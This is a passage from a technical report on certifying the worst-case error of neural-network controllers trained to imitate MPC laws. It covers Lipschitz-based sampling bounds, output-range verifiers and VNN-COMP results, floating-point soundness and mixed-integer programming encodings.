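Even with a perfect analysis of the network, a designer who knew the reference law only through its sampled values and L_κ could not certify an error bound below some positive value. Two reference laws can fit the same samples and L_κ but differ elsewhere, and the certificate must hold for both.

Let r(x) be the distance from x to the nearest sample. It is zero at the samples and reaches δ at the state farthest from them. Moving a distance h changes the distance to each sample by at most h, so r has Lipschitz constant 1. Now define

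κ₁(x) = L_κ r(x) and κ₂(x) = −L_κ r(x).

Both laws have Lipschitz constant L_κ, and both are zero at every sample. At the farthest state they differ by 2L_κδ, so any output the network gives there is at least L_κδ away from one of them. The designer has the same information in both cases, so the certificate must hold for both laws and cannot be smaller than L_κδ.

For the reactor, L_κδ is 3.1531 · 0.0060122 ≈ 0.019, and the certified bound is 0.0414. With labels this uninformative, even a perfect analysis of the network would improve the bound by a factor of only about 2.2. Meeting the budget of 0.05 would likewise require a radius of at most 0.0159, or about 130,000 samples on the reactor's grid. That is far fewer than 6.4 million, but it still grows exponentially with the number of states.

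If two neighbouring labels differ by exactly L_κ times the distance between their samples, the law must be linear on the line segment between the samples. The uncertainty is greatest where neighbouring labels are equal. MPC laws often have such regions because the input stays at one of its limits. The true law is constant there, but a law with the same Lipschitz constant and the same labels could leave the limit and return between any two samples.

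To get below the floor, the designer needs more information about the law than its sampled values and Lipschitz constant. In linear MPC, solving the problem at one sampled state also identifies the active constraints, which determine the law's affine formula on a whole polyhedron around that state.

Without such knowledge, a designer can at least remove L_NN from the calculation. For a controller with one input, the reference law at x lies above every κ(x_i) − L_κ‖x − x_i‖ and below every κ(x_i) + L_κ‖x − x_i‖. Comparing the network's output with the tightest of these lower and upper bounds gives the best error bound that the samples and L_κ allow. This comparison requires knowing which values the network can output in each small region, which takes more work than computing one Lipschitz constant for the whole network.

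### Learning a network to uniform accuracy

Berner and colleagues prove a related limit for targets about which even less is known. Their target is an unknown ReLU network on the unit cube with n inputs and L ≥ 3 layers, counting the output layer. Its hidden layers have width up to 3n, and its weights and biases are at most c in size. Suppose an algorithm can reconstruct every such network to uniform accuracy ε from m samples. Then

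m ≥ (Ω / (32nε))ⁿ, where Ω = c^L (3n)^(L−1) / 48.

For ε = 1/1024, this simplifies to m ≥ (2c^L (3n)^(L−2))ⁿ. With four inputs, hidden layers of width 12 and weights of at most 1, the minimum is 24⁴ ≈ 330,000 samples for two hidden layers and 288⁴ ≈ 6.9 billion for three. For the 15-input example at the beginning of the report, the minimum is about 10¹⁶⁰ samples.

The proof builds on the bump that every sample misses. Berner and colleagues consider a grid of possible positions for the bump in the cube, with enough positions that any m samples miss at least half of them. An algorithm cannot distinguish a bump at a missed position from zero, so its average error over all positions is large however it draws its samples, even at random.

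They also use a Lipschitz argument to prove an upper bound on the number of samples needed. The limits on the weights imply a Lipschitz constant for every network in the class, so an algorithm can sample a grid and copy the value of a nearby sample. For hidden layers of width B, this takes at most (n c^L B^(L−1)/ε)ⁿ samples. Both bounds grow as ε^(−n), so knowing the target's architecture gives no better rate than knowing a Lipschitz constant. But with four inputs and width 12, the upper bound is about 4 × 10¹⁷ times the lower bound, and they conjecture that neither is optimal.

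This difficulty arises only when the error is measured in the uniform norm and the class of functions is rich. The number of samples needed for a small mean squared error grows only polynomially with the number of inputs. If the function is a polynomial in one variable of degree less than m, then m samples determine it exactly.

The theorem is about learning an unknown function from samples, so it does not apply to checking a network whose weights are known. Random samples easily miss the thirteen-neuron spike from the first section, but anyone who reads the weights can locate it at once. If the reference law also has a known formula, as in linear MPC, the error is a fully known function, and its maximum can be found from the formulas alone, though the computation may be long.

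Nonlinear MPC is closer to the theorem's setting, because the designer usually learns the control law's values one state at a time. A proved Lipschitz constant then greatly reduces the number of samples needed, since the hard targets in the proof are networks with very steep slopes, but the number still grows exponentially.

Experiments in the same paper suggest that training can also miss spikes in targets that were not specially constructed. Berner and colleagues trained networks to imitate target networks with random weights and one or three inputs, in 8,640 runs with 100 to 100,000 samples each. The largest errors were clearly above the average errors, and with one input the largest errors nearly stopped shrinking as the number of samples grew. In one run with 100 samples, spikes between the samples raised the largest error to 0.0027, while the mean absolute error was 0.00024. These figures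 come from the worst of 40 targets, and the paper does not establish how common such targets are. A random network may also be a poor model of an MPC law.

### Networks that are too smooth

Lowering L_NN reduces the number of samples, but a network that is flatter than the reference law must make errors. Suppose the reference law attains its steepest slope between two states x and y at distance d, so that ‖κ(x) − κ(y)‖ = L_κd. Since κ = κ_NN − e,

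L_κd ≤ ‖κ_NN(x) − κ_NN(y)‖ + ‖e(x)‖ + ‖e(y)‖ ≤ L_NN d + 2 sup‖e‖,

and therefore

sup‖e‖ ≥ (L_κ − L_NN)d/2.

For their drone, Alsmeier and colleagues estimated L_κ at about 20, and the thrust has a range of 60 N. If the control law crossed the whole range at this slope, it would take a distance of 3 in the state space. A network with L_NN = 10 would then be wrong by at least 15 N somewhere, five times the error budget of 3 N. Staying within the budget would require an L_NN of at least 18, and the paper's limit was 25.

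The limit on L_NN cannot make a certificate false. If the samples are dense enough, the error appears in the labels during training, and the network fails the final check. The designer then has to raise the limit and collect more data. Overestimating the network's Lipschitz constant makes this more likely.

The lower bound on the error depends more on the height of a steep stretch than on its slope. If the control law changes by h over a distance d, the same argument gives sup‖e‖ ≥ (h − L_NN d)/2. For a stretch with slope 100 that raises the control input by only 0.02, this lower bound is at most 0.01.

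### Reference laws that jump

If h stays fixed while d shrinks to zero, the law jumps and has no Lipschitz constant. The lower bound then becomes the h/2 from the first section. A continuous network can therefore meet a budget ε only if no jump is larger than 2ε, which is 0.10 mol/L for the reactor and 6 N for the drone.

The resulting error can be dangerous. Suppose a vehicle is heading for an obstacle, and its MPC avoids it by steering left from states on the left of the centre line and right from states on the right. Near the line, a continuous network has to pass through the commands in between, including straight ahead, which is the average of the two plans and hits the obstacle.

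When the solution is not unique, Alsmeier and colleagues follow one branch consistently as the state varies. In the example, the reference law would keep steering left even from some states on the right. This removes the jump at the centre line, but the law still has to switch where the vehicle can no longer get around on the left.

A designer can also train one network per branch and switch between them by a fixed rule, but the reference law must then use the same rule. If the two switched at slightly different states, the error in the region between the switching surfaces would be as large as the jump, even though either plan might be safe there. Alsmeier and colleagues mention controllers made of several specialised networks as future work.

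A continuous law can lack a Lipschitz constant too. The function √|x| has no largest slope near zero, but its values at two states never differ by more than the square root of their distance. The sample-based proof still works if √δ replaces L_κδ:

sup|e| ≤ ε_D + √δ + L_NN δ.

Halving the √δ term requires a much denser grid. The radius δ must shrink to a quarter of its size, which multiplies the number of samples by 4 with one state variable and by 256 with four.

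### Local constants and partitioned domains

A global constant forces the designer to sample the whole domain as densely as its steepest part. If the designer splits the domain into regions and proves a separate constant L_j for the sum of the two slopes in each, region j needs only the radius (ε − ε_D)/L_j. The total number of samples is then proportional to

Σ v_j L_jⁿ,

where v_j is the volume of region j. Suppose that, with four states, the full constant applies to 1% of the volume and a quarter of it is enough everywhere else. The count falls to 0.01 + 0.99/256 ≈ 1.4% of its previous value, or from 6.4 million to about 89,000 for the reactor.

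The network's part of L_j is easier to obtain, because the local methods of the previous section give it with one computation per region. For the reference law, the designer needs a proved bound on the slope in each region, which finite differences cannot provide. The problem of samples on the wrong side of a boundary also recurs at every border between regions.

The number of regions grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Cutting every coordinate in half produces 16 regions with four state variables and 4,096 with twelve. Cutting each coordinate into ten slices produces 10¹² regions with twelve. A program can limit the number by splitting only where the local Lipschitz constants are large, which works well if the steep part of the control law is small and compact. This helps little if the law has steep folds throughout the domain.

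Alsmeier and colleagues name partitioning as future work, along with sampling near the trajectories the system follows. Such sampling could avoid covering the whole domain, but it needs a proof that the system stays near those trajectories.

### A test on a double integrator

Local constants did not rescue the slope condition in a test by Schwan and colleagues. They used a double integrator, a simple model of a mass pushed along a frictionless track:

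x₁⁺ = x₁ + x₂ and x₂⁺ = x₂ + u.

Here x₁ is the position, x₂ the velocity and u the force, which is limited to ±1. The experiment used ReLU networks of many sizes, trained on 1,000 solutions of a linear MPC problem. It applied the two theorems of Fabiani and Goulart to these networks, one for reaching a neighbourhood of the origin and one for converging to the origin.

Guaranteeing arrival near the origin required a uniform error below 0.1673, or about 8% of the input range, which sufficiently large networks achieved. Guaranteeing convergence to the origin required a uniform error below 0.0010, and the error's Lipschitz constant had to be below 0.0436 in the region where the MPC law is linear. No network met the 0.0010 error limit. The Lipschitz constants were generally orders of magnitude too large, so better accuracy alone would not have been enough to guarantee convergence.

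The threshold of 0.0436 is hard to meet. Solving the linear control problem with the paper's cost weights gives the law u ≈ −0.58x₁ − 1.55x₂ in that region, with an ∞-norm Lipschitz constant of 2.12, so every affine piece of the network there must reproduce these two gains to within about 2%.

Part of the difficulty comes from the proof. If the errors in the two gains are constant, the loop remains stable as long as their sizes add up to less than 0.58, which is thirteen times the threshold. Errors that vary with the state can do more harm, so the true limit for general errors may be lower. But a constant a hundred times the threshold also exceeds 0.58, so a sharper theorem of the same kind would probably still have failed for many of these networks.

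Schwan and colleagues then checked directly whether the MPC's optimal cost decreases at each step under the network. This proved asymptotic stability for all the networks except some with one hidden layer and 8 to 12 neurons. It even succeeded for some small networks whose uniform error was above 0.1673. They attribute the failures to chance in training. A network can pass the direct check even if a small piece has the wrong slope, as long as the cost still falls there, which is probably why the check succeeded so much more often.

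The comparison uses one system with two state variables, and the two results apply to different sets of starting states. The uniform-error theorem applies to a level set chosen in advance, while the theorem that justifies the direct check guarantees convergence from some neighbourhood of the origin.

The same paper uses a Lipschitz constant to estimate how large a region a network can stabilise in a power converter, and calls the result "very conservative". The scalar loop, where the next state is 1.2x + u, shows why. Suppose the next state must stay in [−1, 1] and we know only that |u| ≤ 0.7|x|. This bound allows u = +0.7x, so we can guarantee the requirement only for |x| ≤ 1/(1.2 + 0.7) ≈ 0.53. If the network actually applies u = −0.7x, the next state is 0.5x, which stays in [−1, 1] for every |x| ≤ 2.

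### Measurement noise and tampering

A network's Lipschitz constant L_NN is the right tool for bounding how much a measurement error can change a command. If the sensors report x̂ instead of x and ‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ν, the network's output changes by at most L_NN ν. This bound requires no samples or reference law, and it holds in any number of dimensions.

The result also combines easily with an error bound. If the network's uniform error is at most ε_c, then

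‖κ_NN(x̂) − κ(x)‖ ≤ ‖κ_NN(x̂) − κ_NN(x)‖ + ‖κ_NN(x) − κ(x)‖ ≤ L_NN ν + ε_c.

For the reactor, the bound of 0.0414 leaves 0.0086 of the budget unused. With L_NN = 3.4999, the controller can tolerate measurement errors of up to 0.0025 mol/L in the Euclidean norm. If all four sensors may be wrong by the same amount, each can be off by about 0.0012 mol/L. These figures are conditional on the reactor's estimated L_κ because ε_c depends on it. The bound L_NN ν on the effect of the noise does not depend on that estimate.

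The inequality holds for every measurement error of size ν, whether the error is random or chosen by an attacker who knows the network's weights. The guarantee still holds if the attacker chooses a new error at each step, because the error budget already allows for the worst disturbance every time. It no longer holds if the attacker can write arbitrary values into the readings. The change in the reactor's command is then limited only by the width of the input range, 0.50 mol/L, provided the controller clips its output.

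## Bounding the network's output range

Output-range analysis computes an interval that contains every output a network can produce over a given box of states. A Lipschitz constant instead limits how much the output can change between two states. When range analysis is applied to the difference κ_NN − κ between the network and the reference law, it bounds the approximation error at every state in the box. This requires no samples if the reference law has a formula.

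The clipped law from the earlier sections, with its sign reversed, is small enough to work through by hand. With ReLU(z) = max(0, z), let

f(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x − 1) − 1

on the domain [−2, 2]. The network clips x to [−1, 1], so its exact output range is [−1, 1]. The layer-product bound gives it a Lipschitz constant of 2. Since f(0) = 0 and every state is within 2 of zero, this shows only that the output lies between −4 and 4.

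### Intervals

Interval arithmetic follows the network layer by layer and records the smallest and largest value each neuron can take. Call the outputs of the two neurons h₁ = ReLU(x + 1) and h₂ = ReLU(x − 1). For x in [−2, 2]:

- x + 1 lies in [−1, 3], so h₁ lies in [0, 3].
- x − 1 lies in [−3, 1], so h₂ lies in [0, 1].
- f = h₁ − h₂ − 1 lies between 0 − 1 − 1 = −2 and 3 − 0 − 1 = 2.

Computing the bound of ±2 takes about as much work as evaluating the network twice. The bound is loose because it combines values of h₁ and h₂ that never occur together. An output of 2 requires h₁ = 3 and h₂ = 0, but h₁ is 3 only at x = 2, where h₂ is 1.

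### A pair of lines for each neuron

Linear relaxation keeps track of how each neuron depends on the state. If a neuron's input z stays positive or stays negative throughout the box, ReLU is already linear there. If z ranges from l < 0 to u > 0, two straight lines enclose the bend:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The upper line joins the endpoints of the graph. The lower line is valid for any slope α between 0 and 1. For the two neurons of the example, with separate slopes α and β,

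α(x + 1) ≤ h₁ ≤ 0.75x + 1.5 and β(x − 1) ≤ h₂ ≤ 0.25x + 0.5.

An upper bound on f uses the upper line for h₁, which has a positive weight, and the lower line for h₂, which has a negative one:

f(x) ≤ (0.75x + 1.5) − β(x − 1) − 1 = (0.75 − β)x + 0.5 + β.

The right-hand side is largest at an end of the domain. It equals 2 − β at x = 2 and 3β − 1 at x = −2. These values are equal at β = 0.75, which gives the best upper bound, 1.25. Since f(−x) = −f(x), the best lower bound is −1.25.

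The upper bound depends on the slope β. With β = 0 or β = 1, the bound is 2, no better than the interval bound. The verifier α,β-CROWN therefore adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent, according to its developers' description in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

In a deeper network, the calculation works backwards from the output, replacing one layer of neurons at a time with lines until only an affine function of the state is left. Each replacement requires a range for the neuron's input, which the program computes in the same way from the earlier layers. Loose ranges in early layers therefore loosen the lines in later layers.

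The remaining 0.25 in the example comes from relaxing each neuron separately. The two neurons' inputs always differ by 2, so h₁ − h₂ lies between 0 and 2, and f lies between −1 and 1. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* lists multi-neuron relaxations and cutting planes among the methods in use. Both can add inequalities that link several neurons, like the bound on h₁ − h₂, but finding useful ones in a large network takes extra computation.

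### Splitting the domain or the neurons

Dividing the domain also tightens the bound, because fewer neurons can change sign within each part. Splitting the example at x = 0 gives two halves:

- On [0, 2], x + 1 stays positive, so h₁ = x + 1 exactly and f = x − h₂. The lower line h₂ ≥ x − 1 gives f ≤ 1, and the upper line h₂ ≤ x/2 gives f ≥ x/2 ≥ 0.
- On [−2, 0], x − 1 stays negative, so h₂ = 0 and f = h₁ − 1. The lines 0 ≤ h₁ ≤ (x + 2)/2 give −1 ≤ f ≤ x/2 ≤ 0.

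Together the halves give the exact range, [−1, 1]. Plain interval bounds tighten much more slowly as the domain is split. On a piece of width w to the right of x = 1, they give an upper bound of 1 + w, so proving f ≤ 1.01 would take about a hundred pieces between 1 and 2.

A program can instead split on whether a neuron is active. If x − 1 ≤ 0, then h₂ = 0 and x is at most 1, so f = h₁ − 1 lies in [−1, 1]. If x − 1 ≥ 0, both neurons are active and f = 1. With one state variable, this is the same as cutting the domain at x = 1, but with several, the cut runs along the surface where the neuron switches, which the sides of a box cannot match.

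Branch and bound automates the choice. To prove that a function F is positive on a box, the program computes a lower bound on F over that box. If the bound is positive, the proof for that box is complete. Otherwise, the program searches for a state where F is not positive. If it finds none, it splits the box and repeats the process on each part. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, report that a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of parts at once.

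Splitting the domain works best with few state variables. Splitting neurons doesn't depend directly on the number of states, but N uncertain neurons allow up to 2^N combinations. PyRAT, another verifier, splits inputs for small problems and neurons for larger ReLU networks. *Closing the Loop* (2026) makes this choice during the search. For systems that run over many time steps, it uses the gradient of the bound to estimate how much each possible split of a state or neuron would help.

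### From a range to an error bound

Subtracting output ranges can give a useless error bound even when both ranges are exact. If the reference law and the network are both the clipped law f, each has range [−1, 1]. Subtracting the ranges gives [−2, 2], so the error bound is 2 although the laws are identical. The subtraction includes cases where one law is at its maximum while the other is at its minimum, which would require them to receive different states.

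The designer therefore has to bound e(x) = κ_NN(x) − κ(x) as a single function of the state x, rather than subtract the separate ranges of κ_NN and κ. *ReluDiff* (Paulsen, Wang and Wang, 2020) illustrates the difference with the functions 2.1x and 2x on [−1, 1]. Subtracting their ranges gives [−4.1, 4.1], while subtracting the formulas first gives 0.1x, which has range [−0.1, 0.1].

Nonlinear neurons bring back some of the problem. Suppose one large network computes the difference between two copies of the clipped law. The true difference is zero, but relaxing each neuron separately gives bounds of ±1 at best, compared with ±2 before. The bounding lines still allow a neuron and its copy to take different values at the same state. For x between −1 and 1, the gaps between the upper lines and the true outputs of the two neurons are 0.5 − 0.25x and 0.25x + 0.5, which add up to 1. Splitting the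 domain at −1, 0 and 1 removes the gaps because every neuron is then linear on each piece.

In larger networks, the splits are rarely so convenient. Paulsen and colleagues tested two general verifiers, ReluVal and DeepPoly, on a network subtracted from itself. ReluVal ran out of time after several hours. DeepPoly, which does not split the domain, could not prove that the difference was small, however long it ran.

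### When the reference law is a similar network

Differential verification avoids this by pairing the neurons of two networks and bounding the difference within each pair. Suppose a layer has weights W and biases b in one network and W′ and b′ in the other. If the outputs of the previous layer are h and h + δ, the difference between the two neurons' inputs is

Δz = W′δ + (W′ − W)h + (b′ − b).

The difference between the two networks' ReLU outputs lies between 0 and Δz. If the networks are identical, δ starts at zero and stays zero through every layer, so the proof takes a single pass.

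Suppose a compressed copy of the clipped law uses the weight −0.98 instead of −1 for h₂. The neurons are unchanged, so δ = 0 and the outputs differ by 0.02h₂. Since h₂ lies in [0, 1], the exact range of the difference is [0, 0.02]. Subtracting the two networks' output ranges would instead give [−2, 2.02].

Paulsen and colleagues also rounded the weights of a network with two hidden layers to whole numbers. Subtracting the two networks' output ranges bounded the change in output between −25.76 and 22.93, while the first pass of their method narrowed this to between −0.53 and 6.81. Their tool proved 745 of 842 test properties, and no other tool proved more than 413. *NeuroDiff* (2020) tightened the bounds on neuron differences with convex approximations. More recent methods use zonotopes, which are polytopes that record when several uncertainties come from the same source. *Revisiting Differential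 Verification* (2024) proves that if the zonotope for the difference lies within a tolerance ε, so does the difference between the networks' outputs. In a worked example in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026), the computed difference between two copies of the same network is exactly [0, 0].

Pairing helps only if corresponding neurons compute similar values, as they do after rounding or pruning. A linear MPC law rewritten as a ReLU network usually has a very different internal structure from a trained network, even when their outputs almost agree. Differential verification is more useful for comparing the trained network with a compressed copy. If the trained network has a proven error bound of 0.03 against the MPC law and the copy differs from it by at most 0.01, the copy's error is at most 0.04, and the designer does not have to analyse the MPC again.

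### Reference laws with a formula

A verifier that accepts general computation graphs, such as α,β-CROWN, can bound the difference between a network and any law built from operations it supports. For an affine law, the subtraction often cancels exactly. On [0, 2], the error of the clipped network against κ(x) = x is

e(x) = (x + 1) − h₂ − 1 − x = −h₂,

which lies in [−1, 0]. Subtracting the two ranges would give [−2, 1].

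For a piecewise-affine law, the designer repeats this on every polyhedral region. If the verifier accepts only boxes, a box around the region still gives a valid bound, but it also contains states where a different formula applies. Comparing the network with the wrong formula at those states can make the bound too large. Splitting the box reduces the overlap with other regions. The method must still cover every region, so the work grows with the number of regions, which is also what makes explicit MPC hard to store.

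Polynomials need their own relaxation. On an interval of width w, for example, x² lies at most w²/4 below the line through its endpoints. Halving the interval therefore divides this gap by four, whereas it only halves the corresponding gap at a ReLU bend.

### Reference laws without a formula

A nonlinear MPC law is the solution of an optimisation problem and has no formula to subtract. The designer must first enclose it between two known functions, κ_low(x) ≤ κ(x) ≤ κ_high(x). The error then satisfies

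κ_NN(x) − κ_high(x) ≤ e(x) ≤ κ_NN(x) − κ_low(x),

and a verifier can bound both ends. If the enclosure has width w at some state, the certified error cannot be less than w/2, however accurate the network is.

One enclosure is the pair of bounds from the previous section, which follow from the samples and L_κ. If a verifier shows that the reactor's network is constant between a state and its nearest sample, the error at that state is at most L_κδ + ε_D ≈ 0.0203, about half the bound of 0.0414 from the two Lipschitz constants. The smaller bound still depends on the estimated L_κ.

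Some applications can avoid the enclosure by checking the network's output against the constraints of the optimisation problem. The ml4acopf benchmark in Ladner and colleagues' report does this for networks that predict how to operate a power grid. Its properties cap how far a prediction may violate power balance, line capacities, and generator and voltage limits. This check can show that a prediction is nearly feasible, but it does not bound the distance to the optimal solution, so a designer cannot compare the result with an error budget.

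### From Sherlock to current verifiers

*Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks* (Dutta, Jha and colleagues, 2017) presents Sherlock, an early tool for bounding the output range of ReLU networks with one output. Sherlock computes an interval that contains the output range and whose ends are within a chosen tolerance δ of the true minimum and maximum.

Sherlock finds the maximum by alternating between two searches. A local search follows the gradient, solving a linear program on the region where the same neurons stay active. A global search then uses a mixed-integer program to check whether any state has an output at least δ higher. If one does, the local search resumes from that state. Otherwise, the current value plus δ is a proven upper bound. Every successful global search raises the value by at least δ, so the process must end.

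With δ = 0.01 on the clipped law, a local search from x = 0 moves to x = 1, where the output is 1. The global search then finds no state with an output of 1.01 or more, which proves f ≤ 1.01. From x = −1.5, the local search is stuck at an output of −1 because the slope there is zero, so the global search has to find a better state. Dutta and colleagues reported consistent scaling on random sparse networks of up to 250 neurons and random dense ones of up to 100, and applied the tool to networks of up to 1,500 neurons.

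In 2022, *Guaranteed approximation error estimation of neural networks and model modification* applied range analysis to approximation error. It offers two methods, one based on Lipschitz constants and one based on reachable sets, which suit different kinds of prior knowledge about the original system. Its examples are a robotic arm and the compression of a neural network. In the compression example, the original and its compressed version are both known networks, so bounding the error does not require estimating how the original behaves between samples.

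In each instance of the annual VNN-COMP competition, a verifier is given a network, a property and a time limit, and has to prove the property or find a counterexample. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams competed on 25 benchmarks in 2025. The 2026 competition had 13 tools, 30 benchmarks and 3,618 instances. α,β-CROWN came first and solved 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track. The table gives its results on six benchmarks, where "solved" includes proofs and counterexamples.

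| Benchmark | Property | Inputs | Parameters | Average time limit | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLL Verify Bench | Output limit on a whole square | 2 | 17,000 to 67 million | 10 min | 32 of 32 |
| LinearizeNN | Distance from affine models of a taxiing controller | 4 | 203,000 | 15 min | 60 of 60 |
| ACAS Xu | Aircraft collision advisories | 5 | 13,000 | 116 s | 186 of 186 |
| ml4acopf | Constraint violations in a power grid | 22 to 402 | 4,000 to 680,000 | 10 min | 68 of 69 |
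| ViT | Image classification | 3,072 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 100 s | 123 of 200 |
| VGGNet16 | Image classification | Up to 150,528 | 138 million | 20 min | 18 of 18 |

Progress on ACAS Xu has been especially large. Verifying these networks, which have 300 neurons each, originally took seconds to days, and some properties remained unsolved. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 instances within the time limit. Many of α,β-CROWN's proofs took about two seconds, and one of the harder ones took 12.9 seconds.

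The number of parameters does not reliably predict how hard a network is to verify. Image benchmarks usually check small changes around one picture, so many neurons cannot change sign, whereas a certificate for a controller has to cover the whole domain. TLL Verify Bench is closer to the controller task because its properties cover all of [−2, 2]², although its networks have only two inputs and a special structure with many zero weights.

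LinearizeNN is closest to the problem of approximation error. Its network controls a taxiing aircraft using two state variables and two inputs that represent changes in the camera image. The property requires the output to stay within a margin of an affine function of the inputs over a given region. The specification format could not express constraints between outputs and inputs, so the designers added a connection that carries the inputs to the output layer. The new format, VNN-LIB 2.0, supports such linear constraints and properties that involve several networks.

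These results suggest that analysing the reactor's network would not be the main obstacle, since it has four inputs and 2,305 parameters, far fewer than LinearizeNN's. Enclosing the MPC law tightly enough is the harder task. With a good enclosure, a designer could test whether the error stays below a chosen ε and use bisection to narrow down the smallest provable bound. Ten tests would shrink the range containing that bound by a factor of 1,024.

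### Wrong answers and rounding

A sound verifier never claims to have proved a false property. The competition cannot fully test soundness because the organisers usually don't know the right answer. They mark a claimed proof as wrong if another tool finds a valid counterexample. SobolBox solved all 60 LinearizeNN instances and all 32 TLL instances, but its proofs rest on sampling and local optimisation, which can miss a spike in the network's output. Its developer describes them as "high-confidence but unsound".

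The ViT results are also hard to interpret. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances, with listed times of around a second each, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. The benchmark's designers had removed most instances with counterexamples and warn that it may not reveal unsound verifiers. ACT also gave ten incorrect answers on other benchmarks. SoundnessBench tests for unsound verifiers by hiding counterexamples that standard searches are likely to miss. α,β-CROWN received its only main-track penalty on SoundnessBench. The organisers hope to require proofs that a separate program can check.

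A correct proof usually assumes exact arithmetic, but the deployed network rounds every operation. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) argues that verifiers therefore bound the wrong function. Rounding can make the result depend on the order of the operations, which can change with the processor or software library. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸ gives 0, because 10⁸ + 1 rounds to 10⁸, but (10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 gives 1.

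For a small controller with moderate weights, a safety margin can cover the rounding error. Computing a neuron's input from 32 values and a bias in 32-bit arithmetic causes an error of at most about 33 · 2⁻²⁴ ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁶ times the sum of the terms' absolute values, in any order of addition. If that sum is 10, the error is at most about 0.00002. Later layers can amplify it, so the designer has to propagate the error to the output and subtract the result from the budget. This probably matters little for the reactor's budget of 0.05, but it can matter if the weights are very large or the budget is very small.

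Rounding inside the verifier may make its computed lower bound slightly too high, so it could report a false property as proved. Rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up prevents this. PyRAT's developers say that its analysis is sound for floating-point arithmetic on ordinary processors, but make no such claim for graphics processors.

The 2026 competition also changed its rules for rounding in counterexamples. Earlier rules allowed a small violation of the constraints, so one tool could prove a property while another received credit for refuting it. Under the new rules, the input must satisfy its constraints exactly. If the output satisfies its constraints only to within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the tool receives full points, but the result does not count against another tool's proof. That tolerance is 0.2% of the error allowed for the reactor, but 38% of the 0.00026 allowed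 in *Learning the NMPC with Stability Guarantees*.

Verifying the program that runs on the device would avoid the gap between the model and its implementation. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) studies general software verifiers for this purpose. It notes that these verifiers scale poorly to large networks and that earlier work found they gave many incorrect results in some settings.

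## Computing the exact worst-case error by mixed-integer programming

When the reference law is linear MPC, solving one optimisation problem can find the state with the largest error, without sampling states or listing the law's affine regions. The state x is a variable, and the constraints force two other variables to equal κ_NN(x) and κ(x). The solver maximises the difference between these two. Because both laws are piecewise affine, all the constraints can be linear if some variables are restricted to 0 or 1, which makes the problem a mixed-integer linear program (MILP).

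### Encoding the network

Suppose a neuron has input z and output h = max(0, z), and z is known to lie between l < 0 and u > 0. With a binary variable β, four inequalities describe the neuron:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ uβ, h ≤ z − l(1 − β).

If β = 0, then 0 ≤ h ≤ uβ gives h = 0, and h ≥ z requires z ≤ 0. If β = 1, then h ≥ z and h ≤ z give h = z, and h ≥ 0 requires z ≥ 0. A neuron whose input cannot change sign needs no binary variable. Each neuron's input is an affine function of the previous layer's outputs, so combining these constraints across all layers describes the whole network.

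Schwan and colleagues encode clipping in the same way, as two extra ReLU neurons. (Their formula for a whole network prints l and u in each other's places, which leaves it without a solution for any neuron that can change sign. Their formula for a single neuron is correct.)

### Encoding the MPC law

Linear MPC chooses a plan v of future inputs that minimises ½vᵀHv + xᵀFv subject to Gv ≤ w + Sx, where H is positive definite. Let s = w + Sx − Gv be the slack, the amount by which the plan stays inside each limit. A plan is optimal exactly when some vector of multipliers λ satisfies

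Hv + Fᵀx + Gᵀλ = 0, s ≥ 0, λ ≥ 0, and λ_i s_i = 0 for every i.

Only the products λ_i s_i, which keep each multiplier at zero unless its limit is active, are nonlinear. One binary variable σ_i per inequality replaces them:

λ_i ≤ Mσ_i and s_i ≤ M(1 − σ_i),

where M is an upper bound on all multipliers and slacks. Since H is positive definite, each state has only one optimal plan, and κ(x) is its first input. States for which the MPC problem has no solution drop out automatically, because no plan satisfies the conditions. The designer therefore does not have to estimate the feasible set, as the reactor's designers did.

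With a single input, the designer can maximise κ_NN(x) − κ(x) and then κ(x) − κ_NN(x). With m inputs, this takes 2m MILPs and gives a separate error range for each input. To get the ∞-norm from one MILP, let d_1, …, d_2m be the entries of the error and their negatives. The solver maximises τ subject to

τ ≤ d_j + M′(1 − p_j) for every j, with p_1 + … + p_2m = 1,

where each p_j is binary and M′ is at least twice the largest possible error. The variable p_j that equals 1 selects the entry to maximise. The 1-norm also has a linear encoding, but the Euclidean norm does not.

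### A problem with two binary variables

Suppose an MPC law minimises ½(u + x)² subject to u ≥ −1, for states between 0 and 2. It applies u = −x up to x = 1 and u = −1 beyond that. A network with one neuron imitates it:

κ_NN(x) = −x + 0.9 max(0, x − 0.9).

The MILP has one binary variable β for the neuron and one, σ, for the input limit, so there are four combinations.

| β | σ | States | Error | Largest size |
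|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 to 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.9 to 1 | 0.9(x − 0.9) | 0.09 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 to 2 | 0.19 − 0.1x | 0.09 |
| 0 | 1 | None | – | – |

The worst-case error is 0.09, at x = 1. Each combination corresponds to a polyhedron on which both laws are affine, so a linear program finds the largest error there. The polyhedra together cover every state, so the largest of these errors is the exact worst case.

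### Stopping early

Each extra binary variable can double the number of combinations, so solvers use branch and bound to avoid checking them all. The solver first lets the binary variables take any value between 0 and 1. This relaxed problem keeps every solution of the original and adds others, so its maximum is at least as large as the true one. For a neuron, the relaxed inequalities give the same upper line as in the previous section, u(z − l)/(u − l).

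In the example, the relaxed problem bounds the positive error by 0.495. Fixing β at 0 lowers the bound to 0, and fixing it at 1 lowers it to 0.09. The error at x = 1 is 0.09, so the search stops with 0.09 as the largest positive error.

At any time during the search, the solver keeps the largest error found so far and an upper bound on the errors in the branches it has not finished. The true maximum lies between the two, so a designer who stops early can use the upper bound as a certificate, but not the largest error found. To check an error budget, the designer only needs to run the solver until the upper bound falls to the budget or the solver finds an error above it.

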